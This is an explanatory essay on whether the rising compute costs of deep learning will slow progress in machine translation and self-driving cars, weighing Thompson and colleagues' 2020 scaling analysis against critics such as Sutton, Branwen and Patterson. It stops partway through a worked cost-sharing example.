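# Whether the computing demands of deep learning will slow progress on translation and self-driving

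## The 2020 claim and the terms needed to judge it

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence. A deep learning system learns a task from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, which takes a lot of computing power. In July 2020, four researchers led by Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that the cost of that power would soon hold the field back. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,058 research papers and concluded that progress in five areas had relied heavily on increases in computing power. They wrote that further progress along the same lines was quickly becoming unsustainable.

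The magazine WIRED covered the paper the same month and made the claim more specific. According to the summary of its article *Prepare for Artificial Intelligence to Produce Less Wizardry*, "progress on tasks like translation and self-driving is likely to slow". The article also reported Thompson's view that better hardware was unlikely to offset the rising demand for computing in "self-driving cars and real-time voice translation".

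The forecast covers both translation and driving, but only translation was among the five areas in the paper. The other four were image classification, object detection (finding and locating the objects in a photograph), question answering and named-entity recognition (picking out the names of people, places and organisations in a text). For translation, Thompson and colleagues had data on two language pairs, English to French and English to German. Only the French data gave them a usable trend, because the German systems differed too little in the computing power they used.

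Driving was not among the five tasks. Object detection comes closest, since a car has to locate pedestrians and other vehicles, but the MIT group's test uses everyday photographs and involves no driving decisions. The paper does mention vehicles, but as an example of known objects that methods built on engineering and physics knowledge were already recognising better than deep learning. Voice translation also goes somewhat beyond the data, because the group dropped speech recognition when too few papers reported their computing details. The forecast about driving is therefore Thompson's judgement, as WIRED reported it, extrapolated from other tasks. It may still be right, but the paper's data cannot confirm or refute it.

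WIRED's one-sentence summary also left out a condition. The MIT group wrote that important milestones would be out of reach "if current trajectories hold", and they expected researchers to respond by looking for methods that need less computing power. MIT CSAIL's *The computational limits of deep learning*, a summary from Thompson's own laboratory, describes the choice as finding ways to improve without more computing power or seeing performance "stagnate". The condition makes the paper harder to refute than WIRED's summary, because large efficiency gains after 2020 would be broadly consistent with the paper even though the prediction of slower progress would turn out wrong.

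### Networks, training and compute

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are long calculations containing adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence converted into numbers, passes through a series of layers. "Deep" means that there are many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule. NoisyStudent, the best image-recognition system of early 2020, had 480 million parameters.

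Training is the search for good parameter values. A training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over all the examples, usually many times. Inference means running the trained network on new input, with the parameters fixed.

Compute is the total amount of calculation, which researchers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A network that uses each of a million parameters once needs about two million FLOP for one pass, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. Training compute is what a developer uses once to produce a model, and inference compute is what somebody uses each time the model runs.

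Training compute had grown very large by 2020. AlexNet, which drew wide attention to deep learning by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. NoisyStudent trained for six days on roughly 1,000 of Google's specialised chips.

For translation, the MIT group estimated training compute by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and running time. Inference compute also limits self-driving cars and live voice translators, because both have to respond within moments. One training run can serve millions of users, but inference requires more computing for every sentence translated and every second of driving. A car's driving model is further limited by the capacity of the on-board computer it has to run on.

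### Benchmarks, error rates and BLEU

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. In ImageNet, the benchmark with the longest history in the MIT study, a system assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. The system's error rate is the share of test photographs for which its top guess is wrong. In mid-2020, the lowest error rate was 11.5%.

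Translation has no such simple count of right and wrong answers, since a sentence can have many good translations. The usual automatic score has been BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". BLEU measures how far a machine's output shares word sequences with a reference translation that a person wrote. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* works through an example. The reference is "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." The machine's version is "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars." With the full stop counted as a word, the machine's sentence has 11 words and the reference has 13. The scoring program looks for matching sequences of one to four words:

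| Length of sequence | Sequences in the machine's sentence | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 11 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 2 words | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 3 words | 9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 words | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |

The program then takes the geometric mean of the four shares (the fourth root of their product), which is about 0.33. Leaving doubtful words out of a translation could raise these shares, so BLEU includes a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Here the penalty is exp(1 − 13/11), or 0.83. Multiplying the two gives 0.27, which researchers usually write as 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

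Another candidate in the same example, "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars", scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Most readers would still call it a decent translation. BLEU is therefore meant for whole collections of text, where such accidents even out. The way a team splits text into words can also change the score by more than the gain reported for a new method, according to *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018).

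As a rough guide, Google Cloud describes BLEU scores of 30 to 40 as understandable to good and 40 to 50 as high quality. The MIT group gave the best English-to-French system an "error rate" of 54.4%, which is 100 minus its BLEU score of 45.6. This is an odd way to measure error because, as the group acknowledged, even a human translator may not reach a perfect score.

### Power laws and the scaling exponent

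The MIT argument depends on how quickly compute has to rise as the error falls. Thompson and colleagues described the relation with a power law, a formula in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

compute = k × (1/error)^p

Here k is a constant that depends on the task and the units, and p is the scaling exponent. A scaling law is a formula of this kind, fitted to past results and used to predict a model's error from its compute, size or data.

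For ImageNet, the group estimated p at about 9. At that value, halving the error takes 2^9, or 512, times the compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 512, so reaching a quarter of the original error takes about 262,000 times the original compute. Cutting the error by only a tenth takes about 2.6 times the compute. A field can therefore keep improving in small steps for years under a steep power law, even as each large step comes to require more compute than it can obtain.

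The result is very sensitive to the exponent. In a September 2020 brief for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Thompson and colleagues gave exponents from 7.7 to 50 for the areas other than image recognition, with translation near the top of that range. At an exponent of 50, halving the error would take about a quadrillion times as much compute, which is more than anyone could ever buy.

Two other quantities can change this calculation. Irreducible error is the part of a measured error that no amount of compute removes, for example because some test items have wrong labels or several right answers. Where it is large, a plain power law in the total error is misleading about how much further the error can fall. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given level of performance requires, apart from any change in the chips. When it improves, reaching the same error takes less compute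 than the old curve implied, and the condition in the MIT paper amounts to whether it would improve fast enough.

### What "slow" could mean

WIRED's sentence is most naturally read as a claim about gains per year, meaning that translations, for example, would improve less between 2020 and 2025 than between 2015 and 2020. The paper's economic argument is mainly about gains per dollar, which can fall while gains per year hold up if spending keeps rising. By the MIT group's account, spending was already rising. The compute behind leading systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, and much of that growth came from running more machines for longer, which raises costs about as fast as compute. The forecast of a slowdown therefore also assumes that budgets would stop growing before methods or chips improved enough to keep yearly gains from falling.

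Progress can also slow when people wait longer to use something that already works in a laboratory. Computing costs can cause such a delay, and Thompson and colleagues later wrote in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* that deep learning can be too costly to use in practice. But a delay may also have nothing to do with computing. A driverless car may stay off the road because its maker cannot yet show that it is safe, and a hospital may keep its human interpreters for legal reasons. Evidence of such delays, which is easy to find for self-driving, therefore does not by itself favour the MIT explanation.

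### Translation and self-driving in 2020

In 2020, translation services ran specialist models, which are built for a single task. General-purpose models, which are trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks, had not yet taken over that work. Google Translate covered 108 languages. Its network used an encoder to convert the source sentence into numbers and a decoder to produce the translation from them. Caswell and Liang (2020) explained in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that Google had switched only the encoder to the transformer, a newer network design that relates all the words of a sentence to one another. The older type of decoder was nearly as good and ran much faster, so inference compute was already affecting the product's design.

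The month before the MIT paper came out, the same two engineers reported an average gain of 5 BLEU points over Google's previous generation of models, and 7 points for the 50 languages with the least training data. They compared this to the jump four years earlier, when Google first adopted neural networks for translation. Much of the work behind the improvement concerned data: better text from the web, a training schedule that moved gradually to cleaner examples, and artificial sentence pairs made with the help of a translation model. They still judged the best systems to be well behind human translators in all but the most specific tasks.

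The organisers of the 2019 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, reported that machines had matched or beaten human translators of news in three language directions. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison with professional translators among the judges and with the surrounding text available to them. The English-to-German result held up as a tie, since the translators preferred the human version in 36.9% of cases and the machine's in 34.9%, a difference too small to be meaningful. They clearly preferred the human version from English to Russian, by 42.3% to 34.4%, and also favoured one of the two human translations over the machine's from German to English. So by 2020 machine translation had matched people in one well-studied direction, on news articles, and most of the room for improvement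 was in other language directions and other kinds of text.

Self-driving differs in that recognising things is only part of the task. According to O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the car must recognise obstacles and signs, reason about the rules of the road and plan a route, updating all of these as it moves. Developers in 2020 typically divided the work among separate programs. Neural networks found and classified objects in the sensor data, other software predicted where those objects would go, and a planner chose the car's path. Waymo (2020), the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was by then on the fourth generation of its system. Its earlier Firefly car used cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and what Waymo called "massive on-board computing power" to take a blind passenger through Austin in 2015 at no more than 25 miles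 an hour.

When WIRED published its article, a robotaxi service existed, in the sense that vehicles were carrying paying passengers with no human responsible for the driving, but hardly anyone could use it. Waymo had been carrying a few hundred selected customers around suburban Phoenix without safety drivers since the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). These customers had signed agreements not to discuss their trips, and driverless trips made up only 5 to 10% of the company's rides in 2020. On 8 October 2020, less than three months after the forecast, Waymo opened the driverless service to the public in Phoenix, with staff monitoring the vans remotely. Its nearest American rival, Cruise, was still testing in San Francisco and had not offered rides to the public, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Opens Driverless Robo-Taxi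 Service to the Public in Phoenix* (2020).

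## The case that computing costs will slow progress

The case for a slowdown starts with the argument by Thompson and colleagues that deep learning is computationally demanding "by design". The flexibility that lets it handle photographs, questions and translation also makes it need far more compute than a model built on expert knowledge. If they are right, the same demand for compute should arise wherever developers use deep learning, including in driving, for which the group had no data.

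### Why the cost rises with the fourth power

In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues used an example from cancer diagnosis to explain why flexible models need more computing. Suppose that 100 details of an X-ray are enough to tell whether a patient has cancer, but nobody knows in advance which 100 of a very large number matter. Specialists in radiology and oncology could choose which details the model examines. This takes little data and little compute, but the model stops improving if the specialists have left out something important. A flexible model instead examines as many details as possible and learns from examples which ones matter. It can be more accurate, but it needs more data and much more computation.

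The group derived a lower limit on that cost in three steps:

1. The error of a statistical estimate falls, at best, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Dividing the error by k therefore takes at least k² times as many examples.
2. Deep networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples. To keep that surplus as the data grow, a developer has to enlarge the network in proportion, so the number of parameters also rises k² times.
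3. Training runs every example through the whole network, so its compute is proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters. Multiplying k² by k² gives k⁴.

Halving the error thus takes four times the examples, four times the parameters and 16 times the compute. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times the compute.

The neural network NoisyStudent had 400 parameters for each of its 1.2 million labelled photographs. Having more parameters than examples would normally be a mistake, because the model could fit the accidents of its training data as well as the general pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. Neural networks largely avoid this because developers start with random parameter values and adjust them in small steps.

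The MIT group presented the fourth power as a rough minimum and said the true figure might be higher. The first step rests on standard statistical theory. The second is less certain because it assumes that networks must grow as fast as their data. If a developer could improve a network of fixed size just by adding examples, the computing needed would grow by a factor closer to k².

The group also simulated a simple prediction task in which only 10 of 1,000 variables affected the outcome, running each case 1,000 times. An "oracle" model that used only those 10 variables needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A flexible model that estimated a weight for all 1,000 variables needed 1,500 to match it. A regularised flexible model, which also started with all 1,000 but had a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, needed 175. An "expert" model with nine right variables and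 one wrong one did better than the regularised model on small samples, but levelled off and fell behind as the samples grew.

Deep learning corresponds to the regularised flexible model in this comparison. The penalty removed almost nine-tenths of the extra demand for data, but it saved much less compute, because the program still had to work through all 1,000 candidates. The simulation illustrates why flexible models need more computing, but it used linear models, which are far simpler than a real network, so it doesn't show how much more translation or driving would need.

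### What the 1,058 papers showed

To estimate the exponent in practice, Thompson and colleagues plotted the error rates of published systems against their compute on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. For ImageNet, where enough papers reported the computation needed for one pass through the network, the slope was −0.11. This corresponds to an exponent of about 9, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. Even the low end is well above the theoretical minimum of 4.

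Few papers on the other tasks gave that information. For those the group used its rougher estimate from hardware and running time, which it called hardware burden:

| Task | Measure of compute | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One pass through the network | 9 |
| ImageNet | Hardware burden of training | about 14 |
| Question answering | Hardware burden of training | 7.7 |
| Object detection, named-entity recognition, English-to-French translation | Hardware burden of training | about 50 |

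The exponents near 50 come from tasks where researchers had used much more hardware for small improvements. At an exponent of 50, raising the best English-to-French score by one BLEU point, from 45.6 to 46.6, would take about 2.5 times the compute. A 2022 revision of the paper, covering 1,527 papers, changed some of these estimates, but the forecast WIRED reported uses the 2020 values.

Compute explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet results. Better methods were the obvious candidate for explaining the rest, so the group tested for them by adding a time trend. The trend explained another 12%, and results still depended on compute as strongly as before. With the trend included, three years of better methods improved results as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The compute used by leading systems had been growing tenfold every year, or a thousandfold in three years, so on these figures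 most of the progress came from compute.

The group saw some hope in the gap between the theoretical exponent of 4 and the measured exponent of 9, because it might mean that researchers had yet to discover much more efficient methods.

### What better translation would cost

The projections for English to French are the part of the paper that bears most directly on WIRED's forecast. The group extended its trend to two targets, using the prices of 2020 hardware. Because a steeper, exponential curve fitted the past results about equally well, the researchers reported that projection too. Compute is in gigaFLOP, or billions of FLOP:

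| Error rate (BLEU score) | Compute, power law | Cost, power law | Compute, exponential | Cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.4% (45.6), best in 2020 | 10^12 | $10^4 | 10^12 | $10^4 |
| 30% (70) | 10^23 | $10^15 | 10^30 | $10^22 |
| 10% (90) | 10^43 | $10^35 | 10^107 | $10^100 |

Even on the power law, the more favourable curve, the 30% target would take 10^11 times the 2020 compute and cost a quadrillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year. The 10% target would take 10^31 times the 2020 compute. On the exponential curve, compute for the 30% target would rise from 10^12 to 10^30 gigaFLOP. That is a factor of 10^18, the same as the "billion billion" that WIRED's article gave for translation.

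The MIT researchers used the projections to show how large an efficiency gain each target would require, and did not expect anyone to spend such sums. Reaching a 30% error rate in translation would require a gain of about 100 billion times, even under the power law. The targets are also very demanding, since even a human translator may not be able to reach a BLEU score of 70 or 90.

### Why more compute meant higher bills

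For decades, better chips largely met neural networks' growing need for compute at no extra cost. By one measure, processors improved about 50,000-fold, neural networks grew at a similar rate, and the cost of running them stayed roughly stable. Thompson told Synced, a technology publication, in 2020 that this had stopped being true of deep learning in 2012. He said its use of compute had since grown much faster than the number of transistors on a chip, which tends to double about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law.

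Thompson and colleagues give the example of two image-recognition systems, AlexNet from 2012 and NASNet-A from 2018. NASNet-A had half the error rate of AlexNet but used more than 1,000 times the compute. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase. The remaining factor of roughly 170 came from using more processors or running them for longer, both of which developers have to pay for.

The researchers also described cases where cost was already affecting decisions. OpenAI found a mistake in its language model GPT-3 after training it for more than $4 million, but didn't fix it because retraining would have cost too much. DeepMind avoided trying several designs for one part of its StarCraft-playing system because of the training cost. A large European supermarket chain abandoned a deep learning system that had markedly improved its sales predictions because executives judged the cost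 of training and running it too high. The supermarket case is the most telling because the company gave up a system that worked. But each case shows only what one organisation was willing to pay at the time, and that can change quickly once a product earns money.

In its 2020 paper the group considered several ways to lower the cost and found none of them sufficient so far:

- Specialised chips had brought large gains, but each further degree of specialisation brings less.
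- Compressing a trained network had cut compute by a factor of two in one recent case and eight in another. This mostly makes inference cheaper and leaves the training bill in place.
- Automated searches for more efficient network designs need a lot of compute themselves, because they involve training many candidates.
- Reusing what a system has learned on one task for another works poorly when the new data differ. In one study, image-recognition performance fell by 45% once the test photographs no longer showed objects in their usual poses and from their usual angles.

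The doubt about reuse matters especially for translation. A general-purpose model spreads the cost of one training run over many tasks, so if reuse works well, a translation service no longer has to recover that whole cost from translation alone. Thompson and colleagues recognised this possibility in 2021 but thought the data needed for such a system "might be enormous".

### The forecast for 2025

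The IEEE Spectrum article extrapolated recent gains to suggest that the best ImageNet system would reach an error rate of 5% by 2025. Thompson and colleagues estimated that training it would take 10^19 billion FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

The $100 billion figure depends heavily on the choice of exponent. The article describes the relation between error and compute as a ninth power. At that exponent, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times the compute, which would raise the training cost from about $1 million in 2020 to roughly $2 billion. The $100 billion figure reflects a projected 100,000-fold increase, which corresponds to an exponent of about 14, the value the group had found using hardware burden. Either sum would have looked prohibitive for an image classifier in 2021, but technology companies can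 raise $2 billion far more easily than $100 billion.

Thompson and his co-authors acknowledged that their figures were imprecise and said that researchers would not follow the trend that far. A system that reached a 5% error rate for a small fraction of $100 billion would be evidence against their trend line, but it would be consistent with their view that only greater efficiency could reach that error rate.

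### Warnings from industry and from Georgetown

People at big companies had voiced the same worry before the MIT paper appeared. Thompson told Synced that he began the study after hearing talks by companies whose models were outgrowing even their resources.

Jérôme Pesenti, who led artificial intelligence at Facebook, said at a conference in July 2019 that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the largest experiments they could afford, according to VentureBeat's *facebook vp ai has a compute dependency problem* (2019). He expected companies to keep using more compute and to keep gaining from it, but more slowly, because "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year". The same article cited Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, as an example of what was possible with less compute. Pluribus could take on world-class players after about $150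 worth of training on rented computers.

Later that year Pesenti told WIRED that the field would "hit the wall", as Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* reported. Pesenti argued that nobody could afford experiments costing nine or ten figures. This prediction is more definite than the one about growth rates because it sets a ceiling of around $100 million to $1 billion.

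*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the most detailed version of the argument. It starts from OpenAI's estimate that the compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and gives three reasons why this growth could not last.

Their first reason was cost. They priced the compute at the rates Google charged for its own chips and calculated when the largest training run on the trend line would match some famous public expenses:

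| Cost of one training run | Comparison | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | Search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| about $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's US economy | October 2024 |
| Entire US economic output | | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would hardly change these dates. The last date would move from June to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The trend line rises so fast that even a large error in the starting price would move the last date by only a few months.

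Their second reason was the supply of chips. They estimated, generously by their own account, that about 35 million processors suitable for this work went into data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every such processor in every data centre for three years. If the true number were ten times higher, that point would come only a year later.

Lohn and Musser's third reason was the difficulty of making so many processors work together. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so engineers must divide the layers among many, and each processor has to wait for results from others. One copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters announced in October 2021, took up 280 processors. At large scales, traffic between processors causes delays, which Lohn and Musser considered arguably the main obstacle to larger models.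 Money alone does not remove this obstacle, unlike the other two.

They did not expect efficiency to make up the difference. From 2012 to 2018, better methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used by the largest systems rose 300,000-fold. They also thought the slowdown might already have started, since GPT-3 had used only about 3,600 units of compute when the trend line called for 20,000. (Their unit, the petaFLOPS-day, is what a machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day.)

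These calculations are convincing evidence that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but weaker evidence that it would soon stop growing. Lohn and Musser estimated that training a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million, and that training one with 100 trillion parameters would cost a little over $2 billion, which they thought a government could easily afford. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and progress to come increasingly from better algorithms and from models designed for particular applications.

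### How the argument has changed since 2025

Thompson still argues that additional compute brings diminishing returns, but he draws a different conclusion from this in his recent papers. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the performance of the richest ones, because the leaders' extra spending will bring smaller and smaller gains.

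Their starting point is a scaling law for language models. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, from its training compute C in FLOP:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is irreducible error, and the rest shrinks with compute. In the form used for the 2020 results, the exponent p is 1/0.155, or about 6.5, so halving the reducible part takes roughly 90 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but it is much less than the 512 times in the ImageNet estimate and far less than the quadrillion times implied for translation. These comparisons call for caution, partly because the 2020 trend lines treated all error as if compute could remove it.

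Gundlach and colleagues then compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose budget grows about 3.6-fold each year. They assumed that, for both developers, better hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the large developer's about 14-fold. On these assumptions, the large developer pulls ahead at first, but the gap in performance starts to close after about three years because the large developer has less and less reducible error left.

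Under the same assumptions, with effective compute growing 14-fold a year, reducible loss halves about every 1.7 years. If budgets stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would halve about every 3.3 years. So even under a scaling law that Thompson now uses, an end to budget growth would cut the rate of improvement roughly in half. Progress would slow much more if gains in algorithms also depended on ever larger experiments, a possibility the MIT group raised in 2020.

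Gundlach and his co-authors wrote that diminishing returns set "deeper limits to AI progress" than shortages of data, computing and energy. They were less certain about newer kinds of training. Their formula describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, but reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, can teach skills that the text does not contain. The evidence from existing models was also mixed. Among models sold at a similar low price per word, the best had been catching up with the overall leaders, but the data on models with small training budgets were inconclusive and may even have shown the gap growing.

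Accounts of this work for a general audience emphasize the limits more. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) wrote in a January brief that performance gains "could even decrease substantially". MIT's business school, Sloan, reported that the "bigger is better" approach may be reaching diminishing returns. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Thompson attributed the convergence to rapidly falling returns from more computation.

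In July 2026, however, members of the same group, again including Thompson, qualified the argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that whether the returns seem to run out depends on how one measures performance. Any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, must flatten as it nears the top. Other measures of the same ability have no maximum, such as the number of nines in a system's reliability (99% is two nines and 99.9% is three). In their analysis, this number keeps rising steadily each time compute is multiplied by the same factor.

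Another such measure is the length of task that a model can complete. If a model fails at each step with a small probability ε, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a model that fails at 1% of them and about 139 for one that fails at 0.5%, so an improvement that would barely show on a test score doubles the length of task the model can handle. When compute grows exponentially and errors fall as a power of compute, this length grows exponentially too.

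Many readers need a translation that is accurate enough, and once several systems provide one, smaller gains at higher cost may not matter much to them. A car without a human driver has to avoid rare but serious mistakes over millions of miles, so each further tenfold reduction in errors is valuable. Under the language-model formula, with its exponent of 6.5, each such reduction takes about three million times the effective compute. Nobody has shown that driving follows that formula, but any power law as steep would make high reliability very hard to reach by scaling alone.

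Fogelson and colleagues also restated the economic condition behind the original forecast. They wrote that the compute behind leading models had so far kept growing exponentially, and that revenue had grown fast enough to justify the expense. If revenue stops keeping up, spending will stop growing at that pace. The limit therefore depends on how much customers will pay, whereas the 2020 paper described costs that nobody could afford.

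Thompson has since applied the same reasoning to the use of finished models. In a November 2026 commentary listed on Fortune's *Neil Thompson* page, he and Damian Saccocio, also of MIT, urged readers to ask how much it costs for AI to do a job instead of whether it can. The same month, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported that Stanford University's long-running study of artificial intelligence also supports the broader claim that scaling is reaching its limits.

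## The case that computing costs will not set the pace

Critics of the forecast make two arguments. Some accept that better results require steep increases in compute, but expect better methods, cheaper chips and bigger budgets to meet that need. Others think progress on translation and driving depends mostly on other things, such as text in rarer languages or proof that a car is safe. If so, the price of compute matters little for these two tasks.

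### General methods and cheaper computing

A year before the MIT paper, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then the gains level off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that uses far more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that cannot.

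Thompson's MIT group agreed with much of this. The expert model in their simulation also did well early and then fell behind. But they expected that if compute became too expensive, and there was no breakthrough in methods or hardware, the field would go back to relying on experts to identify what a system should learn. On Sutton's account, that would bring only a short-lived gain.

But Sutton's argument depends on the price of computation continuing to fall, and he did not say how fast it would. He wrote only that massively more computation becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project. That is a reason to expect general methods to do better in the long run, but it does not address Thompson's point that demand had outgrown the improvement in chips since 2012. It therefore cannot settle whether progress would slow in the 2020s.

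### The scaling hypothesis

The writer Gwern Branwen made a bolder argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design they can keep enlarging, training bigger versions on more varied data is enough to produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, and the gains had continued along the predicted curve, although Branwen had expected them to be tailing off by that size.

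The hypothesis is based on what a model must learn to predict text. A program that guesses at random needs eight bits per character. Knowing which letters are common reduces this to about five, and at around two bits the sentences it writes begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. Branwen argued that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, because a model can save them only by getting facts, causes and motives right. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" for a named person saves less than 0.02 bits per character on average, but any reader notices the wrong choice.

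This matters because Branwen's own curve is very steep. The essay used a formula in which a model's loss depends on its training compute C, measured in petaFLOPS-days:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The loss is 1.73 with GPT-3's 3,640 petaFLOPS-days of compute and 1.24, or 28% lower, with a thousand times as much. Halving the loss would take about 1.9 million times the compute, whereas the MIT group estimated that halving the error on ImageNet would take 512 times. Loss and error are not directly comparable, but Branwen clearly did not dispute that returns diminish. Branwen bet that small reductions in loss would bring large gains in what a model could do. Branwen admitted to not knowing which abilities would appear, or when, so the hypothesis included no forecast for translation in particular.

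The remaining premise was about money. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million and thought a model with trillions of parameters might take $10 million to $100 million, even without any improvement in methods. Such sums were large for a research group but small for a government or a big company. Branwen thought the conviction to spend them was missing. The top of that range is about where Facebook's Jérôme Pesenti had expected the field to stall. Branwen predicted budgets more accurately. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), put the cost of training a new large language model in the billions of dollars.

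### The forecast that training's footprint would shrink

A team mostly from Google answered the MIT group directly. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, cited the $100 billion projection as an example of "worrisome extrapolations" from faulty estimates. Their main counterexample was the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017 as a translation network. Four years later, a developer could match its quality with 83 times less energy and 747 times less carbon dioxide. Four changes made up the difference:

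| Change between 2017 and 2021 | Reduction |
|---|---|
| A better network design, called Primer | 4.2 times |
| Chips designed for machine learning | 13.7 times |
| A more efficient data centre | 1.4 times |
| Cleaner electricity | about 9 times |

The figure of 747 overstates the gain that matters for the pace of progress. Cleaner electricity does not make a training run more affordable, and only the better model design speeds up training on a given chip. That design's gain of 4.2 times in four years could not have kept up with the compute used by leading systems, which was growing tenfold every year. Better chips helped more, but most of that gain came from moving off a processor built for graphics, a step developers can take only once.

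Patterson and colleagues also said that several papers, including the MIT group's in 2020, had confused the one-time cost of searching for a better network design with the cost of training the resulting network. The Evolved Transformer, which came from such a search, had therefore appeared to cost millions of dollars to train. A medium-sized version that matched the large original transformer actually cost $40. The search had used 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, and Google saved 15 times as much when it trained a single large model with the new design. This saving is a good answer to the MIT group's objection that automated searches use a lot of compute themselves. The corrected costs also show that the conversion from compute to dollars and carbon was unreliable, but they don't change the measured relation between compute and error.

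The team forecast that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before 2030 if everyone in the field adopted the best practices. As evidence, they reported that machine learning had used 10 to 15% of Google's energy in one sampled week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, even though the use of machine learning was growing.

The forecast had some early support in translation. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models, found that emissions from training translation models peaked in 2019 and then fell. For large models in general, the evidence is against the forecast. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimated the energy and hardware used to train 234 notable models and found that their environmental impacts grew exponentially from 2012 to 2025. Its estimate for GPT-4, released in March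 2023, is 32.8 gigawatt-hours, about 25 times what Patterson's figures imply for GPT-3.

Morand and colleagues suspect a rebound effect, in which developers use each gain in efficiency to train something larger. Such an effect would count against the carbon forecast, but it would not support the MIT one. If they are right, efficiency failed to reduce energy use because developers were able and willing to keep buying more compute, as the optimists about progress had assumed.

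Academic critics of the 2021 article made a similar case in a discussion published by AIhub, *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021). Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University called the article premature and expected costs to fall. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called it "very misleading" because, as he recalled it, it had claimed that nobody was using specialised chips. This was unfair, because the article had listed Google's chips among those in wide use. The hardware it described as having little impact was more exotic, such as optical and quantum machines. Dietterich agreed that brute force was meeting diminishing returns, but thought that better theory would make it unnecessary. He said he would be amazed if researchers were still spending such sums in ten years. Five years later they are spending far more, so he was wrong about budgets in the opposite direction from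 Pesenti.

### Sharing the cost of one model

The MIT projections counted the whole cost of the computing as a cost of translation. When a general-purpose model does the translating, that cost is spread across the model's other uses too. Patterson and colleagues noted that large models such as GPT-3 do not need retraining for every new task.

Suppose a general-purpose model costs $1 billion to train and people use it 100 billion times, including 1 billion times for translation. Suppose also that a translation-only model costs $3 million and handles the same 1 billion translations.

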